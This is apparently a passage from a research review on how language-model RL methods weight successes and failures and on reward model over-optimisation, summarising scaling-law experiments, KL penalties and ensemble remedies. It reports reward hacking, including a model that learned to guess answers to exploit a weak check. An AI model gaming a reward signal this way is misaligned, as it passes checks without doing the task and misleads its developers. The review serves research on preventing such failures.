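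Unequal learning rates produce the same preference for gambles in a value learner. Here the policy has acquired it without estimating reward, and its results would get worse without it necessarily predicting an improvement. Heckel and colleagues note that GRPO also can't be described as maximising some function of p when rewards have more than two values. A claim about unequal weighting in mathematics or programming, where a check returns 1 or 0, therefore may not apply to chatbots, where a reward model gives graded scores.

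### Reward models fitted to comparisons

A reward model estimates a value for every response, but the usual fitting procedure makes it difficult for these values to become inflated. The procedure minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the annotator's actual choice. That probability depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so the procedure pushes the preferred response's score up as strongly as it pushes the rejected one's down. When the two scores are equal, each push has a strength of 0.5. When the preferred response is already one point ahead, the strength falls to 0.27, because the model already assigned a higher probability to the annotator's choice.

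(The two pushes act on shared parameters, so the actual scores needn't move by equal amounts. But the loss itself has no preference for raising scores over lowering them.)

Even if all the scores for a prompt did drift upwards, the policy would not notice. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(r/β)

Adding a constant *c* to every score for the prompt multiplies all of these values by e^(c/β), which cancels out when they are turned into probabilities.

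Stretching the scores, by contrast, changes the best policy. Suppose two responses are equally likely at the start, β is 1, and the scores are 1 and 2. The best policy then picks the better response 73% of the time. If the scores are 2 and 4 instead, it does so 88% of the time, just as if the developer had halved β, and the KL divergence from the starting policy roughly triples, from 0.11 to 0.33. Stretched scores therefore act like more optimisation, and they could bring on over-optimisation earlier if the reward model's ranking is partly wrong. Bradley–Terry fitting can stretch scores because, if one response wins every comparison in the data, the loss keeps falling however large the gap in scores becomes. But the fitting procedure pushes one score up and the other down equally, so this form of overconfidence doesn't require asymmetric learning.

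### Separate weights for good and bad examples

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) lets developers directly set one weight for good examples and another for bad ones, often to make up for having many more of one kind. It trains a policy on single responses that people have marked as good or bad, rather than on pairs. It has no separate reward model and instead scores each response by how much its log-probability has changed since the start of training.

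These weights can change what the policy learns to do. Suppose 40% of people mark a response as good and 60% mark it as bad. With equal weights, KTO's loss pushes the response's probability down. If good marks count double, they outweigh the bad ones by 80 to 60, and the loss pushes the probability up. In general, the loss raises the probability if the share of good marks is above w₋/(w₊ + w₋), which is one half with equal weights and one third when good marks count double. GRPO would not reverse direction in this way, because it compares each response with others that the policy has just generated for the same prompt, while KTO compares examples from a fixed collection with a common reference level.

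Even so, a weight of 2 on good marks may be right if the developer has collected too few of them. Unequal weights don't distort the result if they match an imbalance in the data or a difference in how serious the two kinds of mistake are.

### An illustration of the harmful case

Asymmetric learning could cause over-optimisation through a reward model if it raised the scores of worse responses more than those of better ones. The following example shows how this could happen, but it does not describe how any known reward model was built.

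Suppose a developer fits a network to people's individual numerical ratings of responses, using a loss that gives three times as much weight to a rating above the network's score as to one below it. If the ratings of a response follow a bell curve, its score settles about 0.44 standard deviations above the average rating, so scores are more inflated when people disagree more.

Now take a plain answer that raters largely agree on, and a joke that some love and others hate.

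| | Plain answer | Joke |
|---|---|---|
| True quality (average rating) | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation of ratings | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Score with equal weights | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Score with weights 3 and 1 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

With unequal weights, the joke scores higher than the better answer. Suppose the policy starts by giving each response half of the time, and β is 0.1. Optimising the correct scores would make the policy choose the plain answer 73% of the time and raise average quality from 0.55 to 0.57. Optimising the inflated scores makes it choose the joke 68% of the time, which raises the average reward-model score from 0.68 to 0.69 but lowers true quality from 0.55 to 0.53. This is a small example of over-optimisation, and more ratings would not correct it.

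The example depends on fairly extreme numbers. The joke overtakes the plain answer only if the ratio of the weights is above about 1.9. With 1.64, the ratio from the first experiment of Lefebvre and colleagues, the plain answer would score 0.62 and the joke 0.60, so the order would still be right. If the ratings of both responses varied equally, no ratio would change their order.

Ordinary comparisons would also protect the developer. If one rater judges each response and the higher rating wins, the plain answer wins about 58% of the time, even though opinions of the joke vary widely. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those results would therefore score the plain answer higher.

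## Training experiments that weight successes and failures differently

When a pass/fail check grades a model's responses, weighting successes and failures unequally should not change the goal of training, but it may change how varied the responses are. Several groups have tested this by training copies of one model on only its successes, only its failures, or both with unequal weights. These experiments come closest to manipulating asymmetric learning in a large network.

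Most of these experiments report pass@k and entropy as well as accuracy. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Suppose model A solves every problem half of the time, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with ten tries A solves 99.9% of the problems and B still solves 50%. Entropy measures the variety of a model's output more directly, using the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. It is zero if one token is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens.

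### Learning from one kind of outcome

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, on 7,500 problems, with eight responses to each. One run trained only on correct responses, making them more likely. Another trained only on incorrect responses, making them less likely. A third used both, but gave each correct response a tenth of the weight of an incorrect one. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on two tests, MATH and the harder AIME 2025.

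| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME, 1 try | AIME, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Successes at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |

Every method improved accuracy on a single try, even the one that never rewarded a correct answer. But the model trained only on successes could no longer solve some problems that the starting model could. On MATH, the share of problems failed on all 256 tries rose from 3.1% for the starting model to 8.8% for the successes-only model. On AIME, the share solved fell from 46.7% to 43.3%, but that is a difference of one problem out of 30. Entropy fell quickly in the successes-only run and stayed close to its starting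 level in the failures-only run, with GRPO and PPO in between.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar result with a second model, Qwen3-4B, which they trained with its step-by-step reasoning mode switched off. Training on failures alone raised its accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, about the same as GRPO (93.9%) and as the untrained model with reasoning switched on (94.5%). Training on successes alone made the model worse.

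This difference is surprising because the two one-sided runs optimise the same objective, and their updates would be identical with unlimited samples and plain gradient descent.

Real runs use only a few samples, and chance affects the two runs differently. Suppose a model always solves a certain problem, using one of two equally good methods. Training on failures changes nothing because there are none, but training on successes reinforces whichever methods the model happened to use. If five of eight responses use the first method, it becomes slightly more likely, and the next batch is sampled with the new probabilities. Later batches can shift the balance either way, but a method that has become very rare is seldom sampled, so it is seldom reinforced. The model can therefore end up using only one method.

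### Other starting models

Training on failures alone worked less well elsewhere. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compared one-sided training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that learns from both kinds of response. They used three models:

| Starting model | Successes only | Failures only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | Reward improved, but less than with DAPO | Reward improved, but less than with DAPO |
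| Qwen3-8B-Base | Model learned to guess answers without working | Reward fluctuated; output became garbled |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning got worse | Reasoning got worse |

Qwen2.5-7B-Math had already been trained on a lot of reasoning data, which may be why it could improve with only one kind of feedback. Even with this model, training on failures alone only matched DAPO's pass@32, so the strongest claims for learning from failure may depend on the starting model.

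Tang and colleagues also varied the weights on successes and failures in Qwen2.5-7B-Math, multiplying one or the other by a factor from 0.2 to 5. The results depended mainly on the ratio of the two weights, as with the learning rates in the resting-point formula. Extra weight on successes made the training reward rise faster, but it lowered entropy and shortened the responses. Extra weight on failures had the opposite effects. Accuracy on new problems was highest when successes had half the weight of failures.

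The scheme that gives successes a tenth of the weight also beat DAPO by about one point on average for each of the three models. The gain is small. Tang and colleagues also took each score from the point in training where the model did best on the same tests, which probably makes all their scores a little too high.

Learning from failures may help a model keep trying longer within a single response. In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran GRPO with and without its updates from failed responses. One task, Countdown, required the model to combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. Without those updates, entropy collapsed and the model tried fewer distinct equations over the course of training. On mathematics problems, more of its responses ended by repeating the same tokens.

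Setlur and colleagues trace this partly to the token that ends a response. A failed response that finishes within the length limit contains this token, so learning from the failure makes stopping less likely. The model may instead check its answer and try another. If each attempt independently fails 80% of the time, three attempts all fail 51% of the time, and ten all fail 11%. More attempts help only if the model can recognise a correct answer. The benefit was much smaller in multiplication, where the starting model rarely checked its work.

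Their final model, a version of Qwen3-1.7B, improved on AIME 2025 from 35.5% to 43.8% with one try and from 65.2% to 67.2% with 32 tries. However, its training also moved from easy problems to harder ones with a higher length limit, so we can't credit the whole gain to learning from failures.

### Likely and unlikely tokens

It would be too simple to say that successes narrow a model's output and failures widen it. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *BAPO*, show that the effect also depends on how likely each token already was. They derive an approximate rule:

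change in entropy ≈ −(step size) × covariance of log-probability and advantage

Entropy therefore falls when likely tokens tend to have high advantages and unlikely tokens low ones. Suppose a model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.80. If a failure lowers the first probability to 0.6 and the other two rise in proportion to their size, entropy rises to 0.93. If a failure instead halves the third to 0.05 and the other two rise in the same way, entropy falls to 0.70. Both failures and successes can make a model's output more or less varied.

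Tang and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed the weights of individual tokens. Entropy rose when they gave more weight to unlikely tokens in successes or to likely tokens in failures, and fell when they did the reverse. Early in training, their method doubles the weight of both groups of tokens that raised entropy, then gradually removes the extra weight. It beat DAPO by 3 to 5 points on average, a larger gain than the scheme that weights all successes and all failures differently.

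The usual clipping limits, 0.8 and 1.2 times a token's starting probability, discourage varied output. In a successful response, a token that starts at 90% can't reach the upper limit, because even 100% is only about 1.11 times its starting probability. A token that starts at 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%. The upper limit therefore restricts only the less likely tokens, whose reinforcement would make the output more varied. DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28 so that these tokens can be reinforced more.

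Xi and colleagues tested each limit separately. Raising the upper limit improved performance and slowed the loss of entropy. Lowering the lower limit, which lets in more unlikely tokens from failures, hurt performance and sped up the loss of entropy. Their method, BAPO, adjusts the limits at every update. It raises the upper limit to as much as 3 and the lower limit to as much as 0.9, aiming for successes to supply at least 40% of the training signal.

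A 7-billion-parameter model scored 62.5% on AIME 2025 when trained with BAPO, compared with 59.2% with GRPO. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 80.0% with BAPO and 78.8% with GRPO. A small Llama-based model improved from 58.4% to 66.0% on MATH. These gains came from giving successes more influence, whereas Zhu and colleagues got their best results by giving them less.

### When failures already dominate

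The two findings are easier to reconcile given that successes supplied less than half of both the tokens and the total training signal in the GRPO runs that Xi and colleagues examined. Models fail often early in training, and they write longer responses to hard problems.

GRPO's advantages add up to zero within each group, but differences in response length can still give successes and failures unequal total weight. Suppose one of four responses in a group succeeds, and the algorithm counts every token equally. If the success is 1,000 tokens long and each failure is 3,000, the failures together carry three times as much weight as the success.

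*ASymPO* (2026) describes another source of imbalance. Some systems train without a record of how likely each response was when the model produced it. Successes and failures can then enter the loss on different scales, even if their advantages cancel out. This may make training unstable.

So when this kind of training develops an imbalance that nobody designed, it often gives more weight to failures, the reverse of the optimistic pattern that Lefebvre and colleagues reported in people. The two are only partly comparable, because people's fitted learning rates describe how strongly they react to each surprise, whereas much of the imbalance in training comes from the number and length of failures.

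How much to favour successes also depends on the age of the responses. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied the method of favouring successes by lowering the baseline. They prove that learning from old responses improves the policy if the baseline is no higher than the average reward. In simulated slot-machine tasks and in language-model training, they found that a model can safely use both kinds of feedback on fresh responses, but does better with more emphasis on successes when the responses are old. Cao and colleagues offer the intuition that a different policy's failure may not be worth learning from, because the current policy might never make that mistake.

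*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compares this method with GRPO on old responses. The method scored higher on average across seven mathematics tests (48.4% against 46.4%), but results varied by test. It was more accurate on MATH500 (79.2% against 70.2%) and a set of olympiad problems (43.8% against 40.4%), and less accurate on the competition problems in AIME 2025 (14.2% against 18.5%), AIME 2024 and AMC23. Favouring successes on old data may therefore help with some kinds of problem and hurt with others, and difficulty alone doesn't explain the difference.

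Old data can't explain all the disagreement, though. Tang and colleagues split each batch into 16 successive updates, so the later updates used slightly outdated responses, but training still worked best with more weight on failures.

### Changing the balance on its own

Comparisons like these are hard to interpret because a new weighting usually changes several things at once. Lowering the baseline, for example, changes the balance between successes and failures by different amounts on easy and hard problems. Decugis and colleagues therefore tested a version of GRPO that divides the advantage of every failure by the same number.

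Qwen 2.5 7B's entropy collapsed when successes had more weight and rose when failures did. The table shows the percentage of LiveCodeBench v6 programming problems that this model solved. The method in the fifth row balances successes and failures but gives hard problems more weight.

| Training | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 15.2 | 42.3 | 52.2 |
| Successes only | 29.4 | 45.3 | 55.8 |
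| Equal weights | 37.4 | 53.6 | 62.5 |
| Failures count double | 35.7 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Equal weights, more weight on hard problems | 40.3 | 56.6 | 66.0 |
| FADE (adjusts both during training) | 40.7 | 58.0 | 68.2 |

The model trained only on successes again did worst of the trained models, although here it still solved more problems in 100 tries than before training. Counting failures double raised entropy but did not improve any of the three scores. On AIME 2024, which tests mathematics rather than programming, it seemed to help on a single try (43.1% against 37.9%), but each figure has a standard deviation of about 5 points.

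Higher entropy doesn't guarantee a useful variety of answers. Across the methods Decugis and colleagues compared, it went with slightly less diverse output. Extra weight on failures raises the probability of tokens the model never sampled, most of which are useless. Too much weight on failures can also erase what the model learned earlier. In the smaller model, the updates for all problems eventually pushed in nearly the same direction, so they carried little information about what separates a success from a failure.

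Equal weights can narrow a model, too. Decugis and colleagues trained a larger model to fix faults in real software, and modelled the share of problems still unsolved after k tries as a power law, proportional to k^−b. Training with equal weights lowered b from 0.39 to 0.34. Ten times as many tries would cut the unsolved share to about 41% of its previous size when b is 0.39, and to about 46% when b is 0.34. Putting more weight on hard problems kept b at 0.39. A model that gains little from extra tries may therefore have trained too much on problems it could already partly solve, so its pass@k curve alone can't show that it learned too much from success.

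Their practical advice is to start with equal weights and add weight to failures only if entropy collapses. FADE does this automatically. The best settings gave failures two to three times the weight of successes for the 7-billion-parameter model, but only 1.25 times for a 32-billion-parameter model. The larger model's successes were more varied, so reinforcing them was less likely to limit it to a few kinds of response.

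### Narrowing and overrating

A model whose outputs have narrowed resembles a person who repeats choices out of habit. When people repeat a choice, researchers have to work out whether the cause is habit or an inflated estimate of the reward. In these experiments the weights are known, and extra weight on successes produces repetition even though the model keeps no estimate of reward.

Zhu and colleagues call models trained on successes "overconfident". They infer this from low entropy and from how often the model solved a training problem on all eight tries, so by "overconfident" they mean that probability is concentrated on a few responses. Suppose a model narrowed in this way gives the same answer to each question 95% of the time, and that answer is right for 70% of the questions. If confidence is measured by agreement between repeated answers, the model is overconfident by 25 percentage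 points. But it might still say "70%" when asked how likely it is to be right.

Zhu and colleagues' best scheme gives successes a tenth of the weight of failures. For a reward of 1 or 0, this is the same as subtracting a fixed baseline of 0.91, because a success then has an advantage of 0.09 and a failure has one of −0.91. In effect, the baseline sets the expected success rate at 91% for every problem, however hard. This inflated expectation causes heavier learning from failure, whereas in the human learning model, an inflated expectation results from heavier learning from success.

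None of the five groups with detailed results (Zhu, Tang, Xi, Setlur, Decugis and their colleagues) reports asking the models to estimate their chance of success or comparing the training reward with a separate gold reward. They measured accuracy on new problems, but with the same kind of check as in training. Tang and colleagues found that when a model learned from successes only, its training reward rose faster but its accuracy on new problems was lower. This looks more like overfitting than over-optimisation.

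When Tang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on successes alone, it learned to guess, which is the closest these experiments come to over-optimisation. The reward check scored a lucky guess the same as a worked solution, and each rewarded guess made guessing more likely. Tang and colleagues don't report this problem when the same model also learned from failures. This suggests that learning only from successes can make a weak check easier to exploit, but the evidence comes from one model, and nobody scored the quality of its reasoning separately.

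The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could train copies of one model with successes counting twice as much as failures, the same, or half as much, then ask each copy to estimate its chance of success before every task. They should compare copies at the same accuracy, because a copy that fails more often could look more overconfident for that reason alone. To test over-optimisation as well, they could train on graded scores from a reward model, where unequal weights can change which responses are favoured, and track a gold reward during training.

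## Experiments on reward model over-optimisation: is asymmetric learning needed to explain them?

None of the training experiments with unequal weights tracked a gold reward, so the evidence on over-optimisation comes from experiments with ordinary training, which doesn't deliberately weight good and bad feedback differently. These experiments can't measure how much harm unequal learning does, but they can show whether other causes are enough to explain over-optimisation.

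### Picking the highest score

Best-of-n sampling, the simplest way to optimise a proxy reward, involves no training. A developer draws n responses to a prompt from an unchanged policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus an independent error, and quality and error each follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 responses then has an average score of 2.50 but an average true quality of only 1.25. For 100 responses, the figures are 3.55 and 1.77. True quality makes up half of the selected score on average because quality and error vary equally.

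As in the earlier example of ten equally good responses, the scores are right on average and too high only for the winners. Smith and Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI give a more general version in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If quality follows a bell curve and the errors are independent of it and also follow a bell curve, each extra point of proxy reward brings a fixed amount of gold reward:

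variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

This is one half in the example, and would be 80% if the errors' standard deviation were half that of quality. It is never negative, so gold reward keeps rising as the developer chooses from more responses. Selection among ordinary errors therefore explains why a proxy overstates quality, but not why gold reward would stop rising or fall.

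A developer who knew both variances could also correct the overstatement by multiplying every score by this fraction. The winner's 2.50 would become 1.25, which is right on average. The ranking would stay the same, so the developer would still choose the same response. In this simple case, the optimiser's curse makes the winner look better than it is but doesn't lead to a worse choice.

### Errors that turn a gain into a loss

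Rare but enormous errors can make gold reward fall. Suppose a reward model scores 999 responses in 1,000 exactly right, but gives the other one a random bonus of between 100 and 10,000 points. If the developer picks the highest-scoring of 16 responses, probably none of them will have a bonus. If the developer picks from 10,000, the winner will almost certainly be the response with the largest bonus, which is no better on average than a response picked at random.

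| Responses to choose from | Proxy, ordinary errors | Gold, ordinary errors | Gold, rare enormous errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The reward model with rare errors is the better guide for small choices but is useless for large ones. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study this type of error in general in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as x grows, so extreme values are rare but still too likely to ignore.

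They prove that a KL penalty may not protect against such errors. If proxy rewards are heavy-tailed under the starting policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy behaves like the starting policy nearly all the time but very occasionally gives a hugely overrated response. For example, if the starting policy gives a response with a proxy score of 1,000,000 once in a million times, a policy that gives it once in a thousand times gains about 1,000 points of average proxy reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.006. Its gold reward may be no higher than the starting policy's. The proof shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training would find them.

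If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that gold reward instead grows without limit as the developer loosens the KL penalty.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve, and its scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. A search for strings with unusually high scores found none worth exploiting. Using the best string 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Heavy-tailed error is a possible cause of over-optimisation, but these tests found little sign of it.

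The more likely cause is error that grows as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. That rule works until the policy writes answers longer than any in the data, and beyond some length the reward model rewards padding. These errors aren't independent of quality, so the reassuring proof about light tails doesn't apply.

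Any such error does more harm when the KL penalty is loose. With a penalty of strength β, a score that is one point too high multiplies the response's weight in the best policy by e^(1/β). This factor is 2.7 when β is 1, 7.4 when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for the gold reward lost by optimising a proxy instead, and the loss depends on this exponential factor. The formula applies to errors of any origin, so it isn't evidence for asymmetric learning over other causes.

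### Replacing people with a gold model

Tracking gold reward through a training run takes far more judgements than researchers can afford to buy from people. Gao and colleagues instead treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, and held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They then fitted smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to these labels. They optimised against each proxy using best-of-n sampling and PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

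In both cases gold reward first rose and then fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that two simple curves describe the gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: *d*(A − B*d*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(A − B log *d*)

A and B are positive numbers that depend on the reward model. A sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and B how strongly it then bends downwards. On the first curve, the whole gain has gone at twice the distance of the peak, which is four times the KL divergence. On the second, this happens at about 2.7 times the distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. (The second curve probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope becomes infinite.)

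Gao and colleagues chose the curve for best-of-n after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had smaller values of B, so their gold reward peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a better position than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect on gold reward as stopping early.

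Gao and colleagues attribute the two parts of the curve to two kinds of error. In their interpretation, ordinary selection makes gold reward rise more slowly than proxy reward at first, and failures outside the training data cause most of the later fall. They inferred this from the fitted numbers and didn't measure the two kinds of error separately, but it is consistent with the mathematics of selection.

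Over-optimisation occurred even with best-of-n sampling, which doesn't train the policy, so the policy couldn't have learned more from high scores than from low ones. Only the reward model learns, and fitting it to comparisons doesn't inherently favour raising scores.

A gold model is only a stand-in for people and may share some of the proxies' errors. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) judged the same trained policies with both a large reward model fitted to the same preference data as the proxies and a separate language model that had not seen those data. The language model's judgements showed more over-optimisation. Experiments with gold models may therefore understate over-optimisation, but that is no reason to think they miss an effect of unequal learning in particular.

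### How far more comparisons help

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026). They derive it from a model in which optimising a reward means choosing among random draws.

Each possible response has a quality drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a share *p* of all responses suits any given prompt. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses. These can involve at most 2M different responses, and any response outside them is, as far as the data can tell, average. So the policy can do no better than pick the best of about 2*p*M draws, and the expected maximum of *m* draws grows roughly as √(2 log *m*). A separate argument shows that a policy with a KL divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K). The lower of the two limits applies:

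gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2*p*M)))

If 1% of responses suit a prompt, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 2.3 standard deviations and 300,000 allow at most 4.2, so 500 times as much data less than doubles the limit. The formula also implies that a developer should let KL divergence grow only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Moving the policy further brings no more gold reward in this model, and in practice it risks over-optimisation.

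Aouad and colleagues show that a developer can come close to the limit by comparing every pair within a group of about √(2M) responses, ranking the group, and choosing the top-ranked response that suits the prompt. Noise doesn't change the form of the rule, because each response appears in many comparisons and the noise averages out.

They tested the part of the rule that concerns data. The gold model was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons, from 1,000 real chatbot requests with 300 pairs of responses each. For each proxy, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward that any amount of selection could reach.

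With noiseless labels, the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in this peak. With noisy labels, about a third of which contradicted the gold model, it explained about 95% to 96%. The number of comparisons itself explained only 57% for the smallest proxy with noiseless labels. But plain log M did almost as well as its square root (99.0% against 99.2% for the same proxy), and slightly better for that proxy with noisy labels. Each fit used only ten reward models. The results therefore strongly support slow, logarithmic growth, but give weaker support for the exact formula.

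Aouad and colleagues optimised by best-of-n sampling and by reweighting the sampled responses as an ideal KL-penalised policy would, so they have not tested the rule on a policy that changes through training. The rule held even though their assumption of bell-shaped quality was only roughly true. For the four prompts they examined, gold scores had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones.

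The analysis of choosing among random draws with noisy feedback predicts how the best achievable reward grows with data, without assuming any bias towards good news. But it doesn't explain why gold reward falls. In the proof, the proxy is each response's expected quality given all the comparisons. This proxy already corrects for luck, so on average the chosen response is as good as its score predicts, and there is no optimiser's curse. Real reward models seldom make this correction, and they also fail on unfamiliar responses.

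### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the best-known of the methods that skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs. Like KTO, it scores a response by how much its log-probability has changed since the start of training, then adjusts the policy until these implied rewards match people's preferences. Such methods have no separate reward model to exploit, so one might expect them to avoid over-optimisation.

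Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found that policies trained with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, also over-optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, they trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven strengths of KL penalty. In place of a gold reward, they had GPT-4 compare the policies' summaries with those in the dataset. As KL divergence grew, the policies' win rate rose and then fell. With weak penalties, most runs did best after seeing only a quarter of the data. The smallest model over-optimised almost at once, while the largest showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO.

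Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fit these results well, even though the methods are quite different. A quadratic curve in *d* fit about equally well, so the good fit doesn't show that both processes follow exactly the same law.

Rafailov and colleagues argue that the problem arises because the preference data don't fully determine the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain only two judgements. One person preferred the first response to the second, and another preferred the second to the first. DPO's loss is lowest when these two responses have equal implied rewards. If they were equally likely before training, a policy that gives each of them half of the time meets this condition. So does a policy that almost always gives the third response, as long as the first two remain equally likely. The loss therefore doesn't prevent the policy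 from favouring a response that nobody has judged.

In a small artificial task with only one recorded preference, all three methods moved probability to sequences that were not in the data and made the preferred sequence less likely. This drop has a simpler explanation than learning too much from rejected responses. Developers usually begin by training the policy to imitate the preferred responses, so any large move away from the starting policy tends to make those responses less likely. The three methods compare the two responses in a pair only through the difference between their implied rewards, and this difference can grow while both responses lose probability.

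### Fresh comparisons in each round

If over-optimisation occurs because reward models have never seen the responses that training produces, developers should be able to reduce it by collecting preferences on those responses and refitting the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated this process four times. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion supplied the preferences. Each round added preferences for 1,000 instructions.

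Over-optimisation shrank with each round as the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed, though the gains flattened after three rounds. In the first round, gold reward collapsed at a KL divergence of about 200 and fell below its starting value. In the fourth, it stayed above that value even at high KL divergence. Some over-optimisation remained with every method tested. Fitting each new reward model to the preferences from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones.

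The policy used to start each round also mattered, and restarting from the original was the safest choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, it could not recover from earlier over-optimisation. Its output had become less varied, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns of this kind. If their curve stays the same in each round and distances add up across rounds, splitting a run into *k* rounds raises the final gold reward by B*d* log *k*. A second round therefore adds 0.69 × B*d*, a third adds 0.41 × B*d* and a fourth adds 0.29 × B*d*. The comparison is loose because the prediction assumes that each round continues from the last, whereas restarting worked best in practice.

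These results help to distinguish errors caused by too little data from errors caused by biased learning. More experience doesn't remove the error of a learner with unequal rates for good and bad feedback. In these experiments, however, more comparisons and fresher ones reduced the error, as we should expect if reward models overrate responses that their training data covers poorly. The error that remained after four rounds doesn't point to bias either, because the reward models were very small and larger ones did better.

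Refitting has its own risks. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that policies and the models that score them can develop the same blind spots as they adapt to each other. Wolf and colleagues' experiments were partly protected from this because a fixed gold model labelled every new batch. Human labellers may have blind spots too, and their new labels would then repeat the same mistakes.

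### Pessimism on purpose

An optimistic learner raises its estimates of options whose outcomes vary. Several remedies for over-optimisation do roughly the reverse, lowering the scores of responses the reward model is uncertain about. The reversal is only rough because the learner responds to variation in outcomes or ratings, while the remedies respond to gaps in knowledge. For example, people may disagree about a joke even when there are enough ratings to estimate its average rating precisely.

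A common way to measure uncertainty is to fit several reward models and see how much they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Thomas Coste and colleagues fitted five to the same data, changing only the random seed. They compared the average of the five scores with two pessimistic rules. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score, and uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a multiple of the scores' variance from their average.

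Suppose the models give an ordinary answer scores of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and a strange one 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 5.0. The strange answer has the higher average, 1.2 against 1.0, because of a single model's error. Both pessimistic rules rank the ordinary answer higher. Taking the lowest score gives it 0.9 against 0.1, and subtracting half the variance from the average gives it about 1.0 against −0.6.

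In best-of-n sampling, the ensembles raised final gold reward by about 30% over a single reward model when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. The plain average over-optimised when trained with the wrong labels, but neither pessimistic rule over-optimised in either case. In PPO training, pessimism reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as strong, which limited performance considerably.

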